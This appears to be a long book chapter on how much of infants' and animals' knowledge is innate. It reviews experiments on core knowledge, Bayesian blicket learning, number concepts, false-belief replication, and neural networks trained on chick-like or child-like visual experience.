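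There is a good case that core knowledge is more like perception than belief. Vision goes beyond what reaches the eye. When a post hides the middle of a rod, adults see one rod without having to work it out. Vision also resists correction, so two lines in an illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. The responses of the cats on the glass and the chicks in the unnatural world resisted correction in much the same way, and might have changed if the animals had been relying on beliefs. However, some of Spelke's commentators hold that core systems are "subject to revision in both children and adults", which would make these systems more like beliefs.

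The screen experiment is harder to explain as a case of seeing. When the screen should stop, the baby can't see the box or anything touching it. Her expectation has to combine where the box was with the fact that it is solid, which looks like a small inference. But she may not be making that inference herself. A special-purpose routine could mark a place as occupied and register a mismatch when something moves through it, and the mismatch might hold her gaze even if she had no idea what was wrong. Such a routine would be more sophisticated than the rule that sends beavers towards a noise, but like that rule, it would guide behaviour without the animal needing to understand why.

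If the babies did look longer because the screen should have stopped, then a five-month-old can predict what a hidden object will do and notice when the prediction fails. These are two of the four abilities that make up understanding. She may also handle some changed cases, since babies who saw the box standing to one side did not expect it to block the screen. She cannot explain any of this, but many people who pack a car boot well cannot explain it either. It seems fair to call this a little understanding, whether or not it involves a concept.

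A baby who expects a toy to still be under a cloth would understand a good deal more if she could use that expectation for other purposes, such as deciding what to lift or whom to ask for help. Five-month-olds do not do this, and we cannot tell from their looking times whether the knowledge is confined to one system or whether they merely lack the coordination to act on it. By the time a baby can lift the cloth, she has had about nine months to learn about hidden things.

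## How do children come to understand what they were not born knowing?

Piaget thought that children construct their knowledge by acting on the world. A baby grasps, drops and bangs things, sees what happens, and gradually builds up an idea of what objects are like. He used this to explain how a baby who cannot search for a hidden toy becomes a child who can. He was looking for a position between the empiricists and the nativists.

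His emphasis on action has lasted better than many of his other claims. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies toddlers and their parents with head-mounted eye trackers. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a study in which parents read their toddlers a picture book. The toddlers learned a word more efficiently when they pointed at the picture themselves than when they followed their parents' lead. Yu thinks children's own actions make it easier to work out what a word refers to. But toddlers presumably point at things that already interest them, which would help them learn the word anyway.

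Piaget said little about how children construct knowledge. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, in *Reconstructing constructivism*, think his theory failed because of this vagueness and because thirty years of research overturned many of his claims about what children know at what age. They want to keep his main idea and supply the missing mechanism.

### Children as theorists

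Gopnik and Wellman defend the "theory theory", the view that children hold theories about the world and revise them as evidence comes in, much as scientists do. These theories represent what causes what, and they often include causes that nobody can see. A child who thinks that her brother went to the cupboard because he wanted a biscuit is explaining what she saw by a wish she could not see. Her theory also lets her work out what he would do if she moved the biscuits, or what he would have done if he had not been hungry. Her theory may belong to a more general framework, in which people act on what they want and think.

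Unlike Spelke's core knowledge, these theories change when the evidence goes against them. Gopnik and Wellman suspect that even newborns may have innate theories, which they begin to revise in infancy. Spelke and Carey think that the earliest systems are of another kind, and that children develop revisable theories only later, with the help of language. Their view better fits the chicks that kept expecting hidden objects to stay put after thousands of events in which the objects did not. But chicks never acquire language, and babies may be more flexible.

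Comparing children to scientists doesn't explain how either gets from evidence to a better theory, since many theories usually fit the same evidence. Gopnik and Wellman address this by treating the theories as more or less probable, using a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. The probability of a hypothesis after we see some evidence is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

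One example is a traveller who wakes up with a terrible pain in her neck. She wonders whether the cause is a clogged artery, a lumpy mattress or bad lobster from the night before. A clogged artery could hurt her neck, but it is rare. Bad lobster is more common, but it does not usually cause neck pain. Lumpy mattresses are common and do cause neck pain, so the mattress is the most likely cause.

### The blicket detector

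Gopnik and David Sobel invented a machine for studying how children work out causes. It lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. The experimenter tells the child that blocks called "blickets", a made-up word, make the machine go. The blocks' appearance doesn't show which ones are blickets, so the child has to work it out from what the machine does.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, show what an ideal reasoner would conclude. They assume that the machine lights up if and only if at least one blicket is on it, and that whether one block is a blicket has no bearing on whether another is. A child who has seen twelve blocks tried on the machine, two of which lit it up, might then give any new block a prior chance of 1/6 of being a blicket.

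The experimenter takes out two new blocks, A and B. At the start, the most likely of the four possibilities is that neither is a blicket, with a chance of 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36. The chance that only A is a blicket is 1/6 × 5/6, or 5/36, and the chance is the same for only B. The chance that both are blickets is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36.

The experimenter then puts A and B on the machine together, and it lights up, so at least one of them is a blicket. The chances of the three remaining possibilities added up to 11/36, and dividing each by this total makes them add up to one. Finally, the experimenter puts A on the machine alone, and it lights up again. This rules out the possibility that only B is a blicket, so either only A is a blicket or both are.

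| Possibility | At the start | After A and B light the machine together | After A lights it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a blicket | 25/36 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A is | 5/36 | 5/11 | 5/6 |
| Only B is | 5/36 | 5/11 | 0 |
| Both are | 1/36 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| **Total chance that B is a blicket** | **1/6** | **6/11** | **1/6** |

The chance that B is a blicket rises to 6/11 because at least one of the two blocks on the machine must have made it light up. Once A has lit the machine by itself, A is enough to explain why the machine lit up with both blocks on it, so that event is no longer evidence about B. The chance for B therefore returns to its starting value. It doesn't fall any further, because A being a blicket is no evidence that B isn't one.

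If ten of the first twelve blocks had worked, the prior would be 5/6. The chance that B is a blicket would rise to 6/7 and then fall back to 5/6. So after seeing the same events with A and B, a good reasoner should think B is probably a blicket if blickets are common, and probably not if they are rare.

A learner who only noticed which things go together would not make this distinction, because the machine has lit up every time B was on it, whether blickets are rare or common. In the simplest models of learning by association, the link between B and the lights changes only on trials when B is present, so testing A alone cannot weaken it.

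### What the children did

Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tried this on three- and four-year-olds in 2004, and *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility* (Sobel, 2011) describes the results. The children saw either two or ten of twelve identical blocks work, and then saw the events with A and B. They all said A was a blicket. Four-year-olds said B was a blicket about 80 per cent of the time when blickets were common, and about 20 per cent of the time when they were rare. Three-year-olds said so about 80 per cent of the time either way.

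The four-year-olds' answers show that they took into account how common blickets were, which is the most important part of the prediction. The proportions who said yes were very close to 5/6 and 1/6, but this doesn't show that any child had a probability in mind. The children could only say yes or no, and a child who thought that B had a one in six chance of being a blicket ought to say no. If they all thought this, nobody should have said yes.

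A simpler explanation is that the children may have reasoned that A is certainly a blicket and that they know nothing about B, and then fallen back on how many of the other blocks worked. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues tested this in *Bayes and blickets* with three objects. A and B light the machine together, and then A and C do. No object is tested alone, so nobody can be certain that any one of them is a blicket. If each object starts with a 1/6 chance of being a blicket, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 36/41 (about 88%) for A and 11/41 (about 27%) for B. Adults who did this with pencils and a "super lead detector" gave ratings close to these predictions, rating A very likely but not certain, and B above its starting chance but below one half. Four-year-olds' answers also roughly fitted the Bayesian account.

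Children can also learn how reliable the machine is. Griffiths and colleagues showed twelve four-year-olds a machine that always responded to blickets, and twelve others a machine that responded only some of the time. Both groups then saw the same events with new blocks, including one whose status depended on whether the machine was reliable. Children who had seen the reliable machine called that block a blicket 8 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had seen the unreliable one. But they missed a subtler difference that the theory predicts and that adults noticed. Another laboratory, using a similar machine, found that five- and six-year-olds discounted a block when another block could explain the result, but four-year-olds did not. The age at which children can do this probably depends on the task.

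The experiments show that children often reach the conclusions that the evidence supports according to Bayes' rule. Nobody thinks that four-year-olds do this by multiplying fractions in their heads, but the experiments do little to explain how they do it.

### Why three-year-olds do worse

Sobel thinks that three-year-olds reason in much the same way as four-year-olds but lack a piece of knowledge. Four-year-olds seem to assume that something stable about a blicket makes the machine light up. Without this assumption, A lighting the machine alone does not explain what happened earlier, because A might have failed that time and B might have lit it.

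In one of his experiments, a child sees three objects, two of which look alike. One of the pair makes the machine go, and so does the third object. The experimenter then reveals that the one from the pair that works has something inside it and asks which other object has the same insides. Four-year-olds choose the other object that works, and three-year-olds choose the one that looks the same.

Sobel and Munro therefore tried telling three-year-olds about causes that they already understood. They stuck cardboard eyes on the machine, called it Mr. Blicket, and had it light up and play music in response to the experimenter, as if the two were talking. They told the children, who at three know a fair amount about liking things, that it would show them which blocks it liked. When Mr. Blicket liked most of the blocks, 93 per cent of the children said that it liked B. When it liked few, only 44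 per cent did. This is still much higher than the four-year-olds' 20 per cent, but well below the 72 per cent that Sobel and Munro got from three-year-olds with an ordinary machine that also lit up by itself. When they told children that Mr. Blicket was thinking about the blocks, rather than liking them, the figure was again 72 per cent, so the talking face alone did not make the difference.

This is good evidence that how well children learn from evidence depends on what they already know about the kind of cause involved. Where that knowledge comes from is less clear. A three-year-old might have learned about liking from living with people, or been born with part of that knowledge.

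Another of Sobel's experiments comes closest to testing understanding. The experimenter told the children that things with blickets inside make the machine go. The machine then lit up when two objects were put on it together, and the experimenter opened a door in one to show that it was empty. When she asked the children to make the machine go, most of the four-year-olds put only the other object on it, although they had never seen it work alone. Three-year-olds were more likely to copy what they had seen and put both on. Unlike five-month-olds who expect a screen to stop at a hidden box, the four-year-olds used what they had worked out to choose a new action.

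### Learning to count

In the blicket experiments, a child starts with all the ideas she needs and has to work out which possibility is true. Carey thinks children sometimes learn things they could not have considered before. Her main example, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, is the counting numbers.

She thinks children start with three innate resources related to number. They can keep track of up to three or four individual things at once, with a mental marker for each. They also have the rough sense of quantity that Izard's newborns seemed to show, which works for large numbers but is too imprecise to distinguish ten from eleven. And their capacity for language includes distinctions like the one between "a dog" and "some dogs". None of these can represent exactly ten. The rough sense of quantity cannot even represent exactly one, so it cannot represent adding one.

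Children in middle-class American families learn to recite the number words in order shortly after their second birthday, and they can point to things one by one as they recite. But they take another year and a half or two years to learn what counting is for. At first they know only what "one" means and treat all the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and then "four".

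A child who understands only the words "one" and "two" cannot hand over five things when asked, even if she can recite the numbers up to ten. She also cannot say what happens to the number when someone adds one thing to a set of six. Carey points out that a child who is at the "two" stage on one such test is at the same stage on the others. This makes it unlikely that she knows what "five" means and fails only because a particular test is too hard.

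The last step is different because the child does not go on to learn "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time. Carey describes it as follows.

1. The child has memorised a list of words in a fixed order. To begin with, "one, two, three, four" means no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. She learns separately what the first few words mean, by linking each to a stored example of a set of that size. "Two" applies to any set whose members she can pair off with the two things in her example.
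3. She notices that the words she understands are also the first words on her list.
4. She sees that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set.
5. She concludes that this is true for the whole list, so that the next word always means one more.

In the process Carey calls bootstrapping, a child first learns words as placeholders with little meaning and fills in the meaning later. Eventually she can understand "seven" without ever having formed a mental picture of seven things, and she has a concept that none of her innate systems could provide.

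The stages are well supported, but there is more doubt about the last step. A child who has worked out the first four words has only three examples of one word leading to the next. Those examples also fit other rules, such as that the words after "four" all mean "a lot", which is roughly what she believed until then. Carey's account describes the conclusion children reach but does not fully explain why they prefer it. If they prefer it because they already have the idea of "one more", it is less clear that they have learned a new idea.

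### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can come to understand what they were not born knowing. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out several versions of his argument, which he developed from 1975 onwards. Like Spelke, Fodor did not count every change in the mind as learning. He thought that learning a concept requires forming a hypothesis and checking it against evidence.

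Suppose an experimenter shows people some shapes and tells them which ones are "daxes". After a while they work out that a dax is anything that is small or red. To test this hypothesis, they must already have been able to think "small or red". According to Fodor, they learned that the word "dax" goes with a thought they could already think. The problem is worse for basic concepts, which cannot be built out of others, because a learner who lacks such a concept cannot form a hypothesis that contains it, and so can never test one.

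Fodor concluded that learning cannot increase what a mind can express. He also thought that most words stand for concepts that are not built out of simpler ones. Together, these claims imply that nearly all our concepts are innate, and he accepted this even for "carburettor". He held that experience might trigger such a concept but could not teach it. By 2008 he had extended the argument to concepts that clearly are built out of others.

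The blicket experiments do not refute Fodor. All four possibilities were in the table from the start, and the evidence only changed their probabilities. Carey agrees that Bayesian learning cannot help a child who is unable to state the right hypothesis, so she thinks something like bootstrapping is necessary. Fodor could reply that when the child concludes that the next word means one more, she must already have the idea of one more. Carey answers that before this, the idea exists only in the workings of the system that matches sets one to one. The child's mind follows the rule, as a calculator follows the rules of arithmetic, but she cannot think about it or use it for anything else until she learns to count and gets a symbol for it.

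Rule and Piantadosi reject the assumptions behind Fodor's argument. They think human minds are unlikely to gain anything in what they can express in principle, because a few simple operations, freely combined, are enough to carry out any computation. Fodor may therefore be right that learning does not expand what minds can express in principle, but it would be wrong to expect it to. In practice, limited time and memory put most combinations out of people's reach. When someone learns a useful combination and can treat it as a unit, she can think things that were previously too complicated for her. Similarly, nobody can write a Python program that makes Python able to compute something it could not compute before, but people write useful new programs in it every day.

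They also deny that most concepts are basic. They argue that any concept must be describable in terms that give it some internal structure, and that its parts may be smaller than concepts. If so, the concept "carburettor" does not have to be innate just because nobody can define it in ordinary words.

Finally, they argue that having a concept is a matter of degree, and they propose to measure it with ideas from information theory. For example, picking out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones takes twenty yes-or-no answers. A child whose mind could in principle express all million, but who has none of the twenty answers, does not have the right concept in any useful sense. She comes to have it as experience provides the answers.

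I think this reply succeeds against the claim that "carburettor" is innate. By Fodor's standard, the alphabet already contains every novel, but it would be odd to say that novelists never write anything new. His argument shows that what learners start with limits what they can learn, but even empiricists can accept that. Rule and Piantadosi's argument is more general than Carey's. Its conclusion is that children can learn the meaning of "seven", which leaves open whether they do it by the steps she describes.

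### Knowing that someone else is wrong

Children also have to learn that people can be mistaken. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a character in a story puts an object somewhere and leaves. While she is away, someone moves it. The experimenter asks the child where the character will look for the object when she comes back. Most children under four say she will look where it really is. At about four, they begin to say she will look where she left it.

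This "false-belief" test matters because a child who passes it seems to understand that people act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. Younger children also have trouble recognizing their own past mistakes. In another version of the test, the child opens a sweet box and finds pencils in it. Three-year-olds tend to say they had thought all along that it held pencils. Sobel notes in *Growing out of your own mind* that between the ages of three and four, children get better at saying both what they used to think and what someone else would think.

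Gopnik and Wellman think children gradually revise their theory of other people. Children first understand emotions and actions, then intentions and simple kinds of seeing, then the difference between knowing and not knowing, and only later that beliefs can be false. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli, then asked the child for some food. Fourteen-month-olds gave her crackers, which they liked themselves, but eighteen-month-olds gave her broccoli. So the eighteen-month-olds understood that people want different things, long before children can say that people believe different things.

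In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence that infants understand false beliefs at fifteen months. *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. Infants watched a woman put a toy watermelon in one of two boxes. While she was behind closed doors, the toy moved to the other box. When she came back, infants looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy was than if she reached into the one where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. Over the next decade or so, many other experiments using looking, helping and other behaviour gave similar results.

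If infants understand false beliefs, three-year-olds probably fail Wimmer and Perner's test for some other reason. Baillargeon thinks the question is too demanding for them, because they have to keep the story in mind, choose an answer and resist saying where the object really is. On this view, children at four become able to express an understanding of belief that they have had since infancy, and that may be innate, rather than building a new theory.

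But infants could also succeed on false belief tasks without understanding beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists several simpler explanations. Infants might follow a rule that people go to where they last saw something, or they might keep limited track of what someone has seen without connecting it to that person's desires or other beliefs.

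### Trouble with the early results

Powell and colleagues wanted to build on the infant experiments and first tried to repeat some of them. They tested far more infants than the original researchers had, but found no sign that 18-month-olds expected people to act on false beliefs. The infants looked for about the same time whichever box the woman reached into. They seemed to have no expectation either way, which would make sense if they realised that she did not know where the toy was but did not work out where she thought it was.

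A test in which infants could help gave a more positive result. An adult put a toy tiger in one of two boxes and left, and another adult moved it to the other box and locked both. The first adult came back and tugged at the box where she had left the tiger. Of 94 infants aged about a year and a half, 59 went first to the other box, where the tiger was. They apparently understood that she wanted the tiger, not the box. But Powell and colleagues did not run the comparison in which she knew the tiger had moved. Even if they had, infants could have passed just by noticing that she did not know where it was.

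*Do infants understand false beliefs?*, by Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), argues that this area of research is in a replication crisis. Of fifteen publications that used infants' looking times to test whether they understand false beliefs, eleven came from Baillargeon and her former students. Most attempts by other laboratories to replicate the results failed. One did reproduce the original pattern, using a procedure that Baillargeon had approved, but with a toy crane in place of the woman. Adults did not think that the crane believed anything. So either infants attribute beliefs to things that adults do not, or the pattern has nothing to do with beliefs.

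Three years later, a test that had been important evidence for the early view failed too. Researchers had reported that when two-year-olds expect someone to act, they look to where that person wrongly believes an object to be. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concludes that the method does not reliably get children of this age to predict the action at all. The method therefore cannot show whether they understand false beliefs.

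In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Baillargeon and some of the sceptics, studied an easier question with a much larger sample. They tested whether people look in different places depending on whether someone else knows where an object is. The 703 adults clearly did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated where someone would go to reach a goal. The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers failed to understand ignorance or only did not show that understanding in where they looked.

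Some newer evidence favours the early view. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reports that toddlers about fifteen months old judge a character by what it meant to do, even when a false belief about where a toy is keeps it from doing any good. But the earlier finding that infants prefer helpers did not hold up when many laboratories tried to repeat it, so this one is best treated as tentative until other laboratories have repeated it.

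Current evidence makes a reasonable case that children between one and two have some grasp of what other people have and have not seen, but only a weak case that they understand false beliefs. This leaves more for children to learn than seemed likely in 2010, although the ability to understand false beliefs could also mature with little help from experience.

Some researchers doubt that four-year-olds who pass the false-belief test understand beliefs. Many children who pass it fail a version in which the character sees the object move and so has a true belief about where it is. They say that she will look in the wrong place, and they go on making this mistake until they are eight or ten. They may be using a rule of thumb that someone who cannot see a thing does not know where it is, and that someone who does not know will get it wrong. This rule happens to give the right answer in the false-belief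 test, but it fails in the other version because the character usually goes away after seeing the move and cannot see the object in its box when she comes back.

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, suspected that children failed because the question was odd. Everyone, including the character, has just seen where the object went, so it is strange to ask where she will look. A child old enough to wonder why an adult would ask may decide that there must be a catch. Schidelko and Rakoczy made the question less odd and gave the new test to 165 children aged four to seven. The children now passed both versions, even in conditions where the rule of thumb should have given them the wrong answer. This is strong evidence that four-year-olds understand that beliefs can be true or false.

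### What the models add

The innate systems give infants expectations about objects, people and numbers without any teaching. A child can also build models of things that no innate system picks out, such as blickets, the number seven or the density of a metal, and she can find out that a model she built is wrong.

Carey's example is weight. Many children are sure that a small piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. They have a single idea of heaviness that mixes up weight with density, and it works well enough for the things they pick up. The psychologist Carol Smith designed lessons that get them to change it. She asks whether one grain of rice weighs anything, and they say no. Then she asks about fifty grains, which obviously do weigh something, and the children have to admit that this would be impossible if each grain weighed nothing. They also weigh a fingerprint on a very sensitive balance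 and draw boxes of dots, in which the number of dots stands for weight and the number of dots per box stands for density. By the end, many of them can explain why a large, light thing may weigh more than a small, dense one.

Smith's pupils compare two of their own beliefs, find that they conflict, and give one up. To do this, they need words or other symbols to state the beliefs, and usually an adult who knows which question will expose the conflict.

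Building a better model is slow, and it often fails. Carey reports that many secondary-school pupils never properly distinguish weight from density, and that half of American students who take the main university entrance exam do not understand fractions and decimals. Children who have just learned that numbers are for counting find it hard to believe that there are numbers between 0 and 1.

The older systems also remain in adults. Carey finds that when a task prevents adults from using the rest of what they know, they show the same limits as infants. For example, they track objects more by their movement than by their appearance.

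## What do machines raised on an animal's experience show?

Chicks and babies start life with brains that evolution has already shaped. Researchers can't take that inheritance away from an animal to see what it could still learn, but they can do something similar with a machine. To find out how much of an animal's knowledge is inherited, they write a program that can learn but starts with little knowledge, give it the experience the animal had, and test it on what the animal can do.

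If a program given an animal's experience learns what the animal knows, that knowledge need not be innate, because experience and a general way of learning are enough to produce it. The animal may still have inherited it, since evolution can build in things that an individual could have learned. If the program fails, it may lack something the animal has, but its experience may also have been incomplete or the test unfair. We can therefore learn more from a success than from a failure, and either result depends on what the programmers built into the program.

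### Machines in a chick's chamber

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared machines with chicks that Justin Wood had raised in his automated chambers. For the first week, each chick saw a single object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, it could choose between that object, usually shown from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour, shown from the angle the chick was used to. In most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore closer, pixel for pixel, to what the chick had seen than the familiar object was.

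The researchers copied the chamber in a video game engine and put simulated animals in it. Each animal had a camera on its head and could turn or move forwards and backwards. An artificial neural network, made of many simple connected units, controlled each animal. The connections start with random strengths, which training adjusts. The researchers gave the network a small visual system and a standard method of learning from reward. The only reward was an automatic one for novel sights, with none for approaching the object. The researchers used three versions of this reward.

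All the chicks imprinted on their object, but only 37 per cent of the 312 machines did. When the object appeared from new angles, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised it, compared with 5 per cent of the machines. Another 21 per cent of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, which was the closer match in pixels. The chicks all turned out much alike, but the machines differed a great deal from one another, even though they had the same design and were raised in the same white box.

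Pak and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in memory, decision-making or action, because similar visual networks had learned to recognise objects in these chambers before. The reward seems to me an equally likely cause. A chick hatches inclined to stay close to what it knows, while these machines were rewarded for novelty, so a machine could have recognised the object and still had no incentive to stay beside it.

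### Seeing without having to choose

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) moved a simulated agent through the virtual chamber on a programmed route, so the agent did not choose its own movements. They trained networks on the unlabeled images from its camera. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to distinguish the two objects. The classifier was trained on views from eleven ranges of angles and tested on the twelfth.

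With 10,000 pictures and five different learning methods, the networks scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But these were convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture and combine the results layer by layer, so they do not have to learn that a shape on the left is the same shape on the right. Pandey and colleagues measured how much this design contributes by testing untrained networks. One with ten layers scored 60.1 per cent, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1. Training added nearly 29 points to the best small network and only about four to the largest one that used the same method. For these networks, built-in structure and learning could to some extent replace each other.

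The researchers then used less built-in structure, training networks to give similar responses to pictures seen within about a third of a second of each other and different responses to pictures further apart in time. This training raised a four-layer network's score from 52.5 to 77.2 per cent. Transformers, which are more general networks with no built-in assumptions about how space is laid out, also learned the task. Almost all the networks that learned from timing did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks.

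This is a success for the general learner, but the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled pictures of both objects, whereas a chick has seen only one and gets no labels. When the classifier could learn from only one range of angles, its scores fell but stayed above chance. In a further test, the researchers removed the labels and checked whether a network could reconstruct pictures of the familiar object more accurately than pictures of the unfamiliar one. Every network could except the largest of the four transformers.

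The networks needed little experience. Pandey and colleagues trained them on at most 80,000 pictures, which they estimated to equal about four hours of a chick's life. Networks trained in the white chamber did about as well as networks trained on the same number of pictures from cameras that people wore in daily life. A single object apparently gives a learner a lot of information if the learner can move around and see it from many positions.

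In 2013 Wood concluded from the chicks' speed that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues withdrew that conclusion. They now think newborn brains come with a powerful general ability to learn from how things change over time, and that this is enough. This view fits the finding that chicks recognise objects badly if they grow up with ones that move too fast or jump. However, a rule that treats successive views as views of the same thing contains a small assumption about the world, that things usually last from one moment to the next. Nativists could fairly say that an innate idea of objects would begin with this assumption.

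Wood's group also suggests that retinal waves could give a general network a convolutional layout before hatching. If so, the chick would have a head start over the transformers when it first sees, and that wiring would count as innate.

### Learning physics from video

Expecting an object to still exist behind a screen is a greater achievement than recognising it. To study this expectation, researchers have mostly tested networks trained on video, using a version of the violation-of-expectation method.

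Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos. It predicts its own internal summary of the missing parts rather than their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail. The researchers showed it pairs of clips that were the same except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They counted the network as right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip.

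V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of the pairs in the IntPhys test, while untrained networks scored close to 50. It got 66 and 62 per cent on two other tests. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, less than two weeks of a baby's waking life, got more than 70 per cent on every property tested in that comparison. The team concluded that a learner does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

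The conclusion is reasonable for object permanence and continuous movement, on which the network did well. In a separate breakdown, it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, which the five-month-olds in the screen experiment seemed to grasp. The figure of 128 hours is also a little misleading, because the network replayed the videos until it had processed the equivalent of thirty years of footage. The videos were internet tutorials, filmed by adults who wanted viewers to see what was happening.

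In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network on video closer to a child's experience. They used 472 hours of footage from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of six and 32 months. On IntPhys 2, a harder test with moving cameras and realistic shadows, the network scored 50 per cent, which is chance. People score about 96. But a much larger network trained on more than a million hours of video scored only 52, so the result is little evidence about whether children's experience is rich enough. Either these networks lack something, or they need something that video does not contain. Su and colleagues suggest that children learn physics partly by connecting what they see with their own movements.

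IntPhys 2 has remained hard. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55 to 68 per cent for a range of video networks, even when classifiers were trained to read the answer from the networks' internal activity.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much further with children's video by changing the learner. Their network receives one full frame and a tenth of the next, and predicts the rest. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the visible patches of the second mainly help it work out what has moved. The team trained it on 868 hours of video from 34 children. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

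The physics tests used short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for instance by pulling away an object that supports another. The network was given the hand's final position and had to predict the rest of the picture. It was right nearly every time, whereas a version of V-JEPA trained on the same children's video was not. Since both had the same training data, the difference must come from the learners. The scenes did not test object permanence, which requires remembering more than two frames.

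Aw and colleagues acknowledge that part of their system is innate. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the network's design, its learning rule and a few short programs for querying it are built in, while the content comes from experience. To find an object, one of the programs shifts a small patch of the picture and checks what the network predicts will move with it, a cue that the infants studied by Kellman and Spelke also used. The network learned from video which things move together, but the researchers supplied the idea that such a group is an object, so the boundary between what is innate and what is learned is less clean than their description suggests.

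A high score can also be misleading. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the prediction error rises at the place and time of the impossible event or somewhere else in the picture. They tested a V-JEPA network, partway through its training on children's video, on 150 pairs of clips. By the usual measure, which averages the error over the whole picture, it got 66 right. In 19 of those, the error where the impossible event happened was no larger than in the possible clip. A network trained on the three children's video scored about 80 per cent on continuity by the usual measure and 54 per cent when Xu and Cai looked only at the relevant place. For other networks, the narrower measure raised some scores. Infant researchers have a similar problem, because the total time a baby looks at a stage does not show what she is looking at.

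Machines are also poor at connecting the senses. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) presents physics problems that require both sight and hearing. People scored between 84 and 99 per cent, and the best machines scored on average more than 20 points lower. The chicks that recognised by sight a cube they had only touched had never used the two senses together before, whereas these networks had trained on large amounts of video with sound. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but links between the senses still look like a good place to search for something innate.

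### The argument over AlphaZero

The question of what counts as starting from nothing came up earlier with board games. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced programs that had become the best in the world at Go, and then at chess and the Japanese game shogi, by playing against themselves without studying any human games. DeepMind described the Go program as starting *tabula rasa*, the blank slate of the empiricists.

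The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. DeepMind's programs had plenty of all three. The programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board, a method for searching the tree of possible moves and replies, and convolutional layers to recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appeared. The Go program also used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated. The programmers left this out for chess, where it is false. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in, and suspected that it would have failed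 at Go.

Marcus also predicted that a system able to handle both board games and video games would probably need more innate machinery than systems that handled only one of them. DeepMind's later program MuZero suggests otherwise. It learned its own model of how moves change the board instead of having one built in, yet it matched AlphaZero at the board games and also did very well on Atari. But it kept the tree search and the convolutional layers, as Marcus would have expected.

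Marcus thinks more innate structure is sometimes better. A young ibex on a cliff, for example, is safer with some innate skill than with a flexible brain that has to learn from falling. He also thinks that success with a few innate tools in one area is weak evidence that they would be enough in others. Go is unusual because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change.

### Is training more like evolution or like learning?

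A chick has two sources of knowledge, its ancestry and its own life. It is not obvious which of them corresponds to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which a network learns to predict text using a vast body of data.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares pretraining to evolution in his essay "Animals vs Ghosts", which *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates to 1 October 2025. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote, in a passage that MarketNews reposted. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, who had criticised language models for depending on human-made data and wanted machines that learn more like animals. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy was sceptical that animals, or AlphaZero, show that learning from scratch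 works. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it could not do if its brain began at random. Since nobody is going to re-run evolution, developers use internet documents to give a network a reasonable starting point, and later training builds on it.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) calls DNA "nature's pre-trained large models". It describes evolution as a whole species learning through mutation and selection, and adds that more intelligent species depend less on what they inherit and more on what they learn after birth.

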